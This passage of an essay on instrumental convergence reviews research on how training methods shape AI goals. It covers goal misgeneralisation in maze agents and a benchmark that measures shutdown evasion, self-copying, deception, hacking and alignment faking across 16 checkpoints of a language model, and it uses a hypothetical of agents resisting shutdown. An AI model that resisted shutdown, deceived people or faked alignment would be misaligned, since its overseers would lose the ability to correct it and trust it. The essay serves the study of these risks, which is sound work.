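Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain these thresholds. If the cheese is outside its usual corner in only 1% of training levels, an agent that always runs to the corner can lose at most 1% of the maximum possible reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best possible score could therefore produce either this agent or one that seeks the cheese.

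They then changed how training selects levels, adding a second program that looks for levels where the agent does much worse than it could and makes it practise those more often. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so it keeps getting such levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of this method taught agents to seek the cheese when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the two goals, whereas standard training failed. The most advanced version succeeded in all three games even with one such level in 100,000, but it relied on exact calculations of the best possible score. With a cruder estimate, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests.

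Each comparison used the same task and the same initial supply of levels, but the training methods led to different goals. A single measure over goals for "agents that learn to find cheese" would therefore be wrong for at least one of the methods.

### A language model at sixteen points in its training

These agents are very simple, and most have no opportunity to resist shutdown or deceive anyone. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for such behaviour in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers have released versions from many stages of its training.

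Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of a model from different points in its training. The earliest version had been trained to imitate example answers. Later training used comparisons between better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The tasks test for evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as convergent behaviour.

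| Stage of training | Tasks with convergent behaviour | Share of tasks | 95% interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 0.30 |
| After comparisons | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 0.39 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 0.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 0.29 |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 0.22 |

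The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting point. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% in the final version, but the researchers did not test the stages in between. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems give a model little reason to gather resources or protect itself. The fall in this model means that reinforcement learning does not always increase such behaviour.

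The size of the change is uncertain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on an average of only about 69% of responses, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If later versions reasoned for longer before answering, the judges may have seen less of their answers, which could account for some of the decline.

The tasks also measure what a model writes, which may not reflect its goals. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and is asked how it would deal with sceptics who might disrupt the event. The prompt invites it to include steps that people may not immediately notice, so a model could describe a secret plan because the prompt seems to call for one. A model that had learned to hide its goals could also get a low score, as Alparslan and colleagues recognise.

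Even if every score were accurate, 25% would be a share of tasks, not of goals. If the benchmark had 40 more tasks and the model showed no convergent behaviour in any of them, it would score 16%. The benchmark is useful for comparing versions because the tasks stay the same. But we can't use it to work out how many of the goals the model might have learned would favour resisting shutdown, because each version is a single trained network, not a sample of possible goals.

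### Systems that nobody has built yet

When the probabilities come from training, a claim about what AI systems will probably do needs evidence about how they are trained. Thorstad similarly concludes that arguments about power-seeking need substantive assumptions about how an agent learns and about its training environment. We can test such assumptions, but the results may not apply to systems trained differently.

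A frequency can be accurate and still be a poor guide to new cases. Strevens imagines a nation that has had 200 presidents, 20 of them named James. If there had been more elections, we would have no reason to expect a tenth of the winners to be named James, because nothing about the elections produced that rate. But if half the balls in an urn are red, we would expect about half of any further draws to be red, because the urn's contents explain the frequency.

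Suppose that 12 of the first 100 AI agents on the market resist shutdown. We have to understand what caused this before we can say whether the rate will continue. If the cause is that widely used training methods reward agents for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, we can expect more of this behaviour for as long as companies use those methods. But if one company released twelve versions of the same faulty model, the 12% is largely a coincidence, and we have little reason to expect a similar rate among later agents.

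Bostrom's thesis was supposed to hold for a wide range of goals and situations, so it seemed useful for thinking about systems that nobody could yet describe. Evidence about one training method doesn't apply that widely. Tarsney similarly argues that theorems that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is a convergent goal in Bostrom's sense.

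A forecaster could cover future systems by giving a probability to each training method companies might use. Spreading probability evenly over a list of methods would bring back the problem with the book's colours, since "reinforcement learning" could count as one method or ten. For the next few years, the forecaster can do better by finding out what methods companies are using and plan to use. For later systems, there is much less evidence about which methods belong on the list, let alone how probable each one is.
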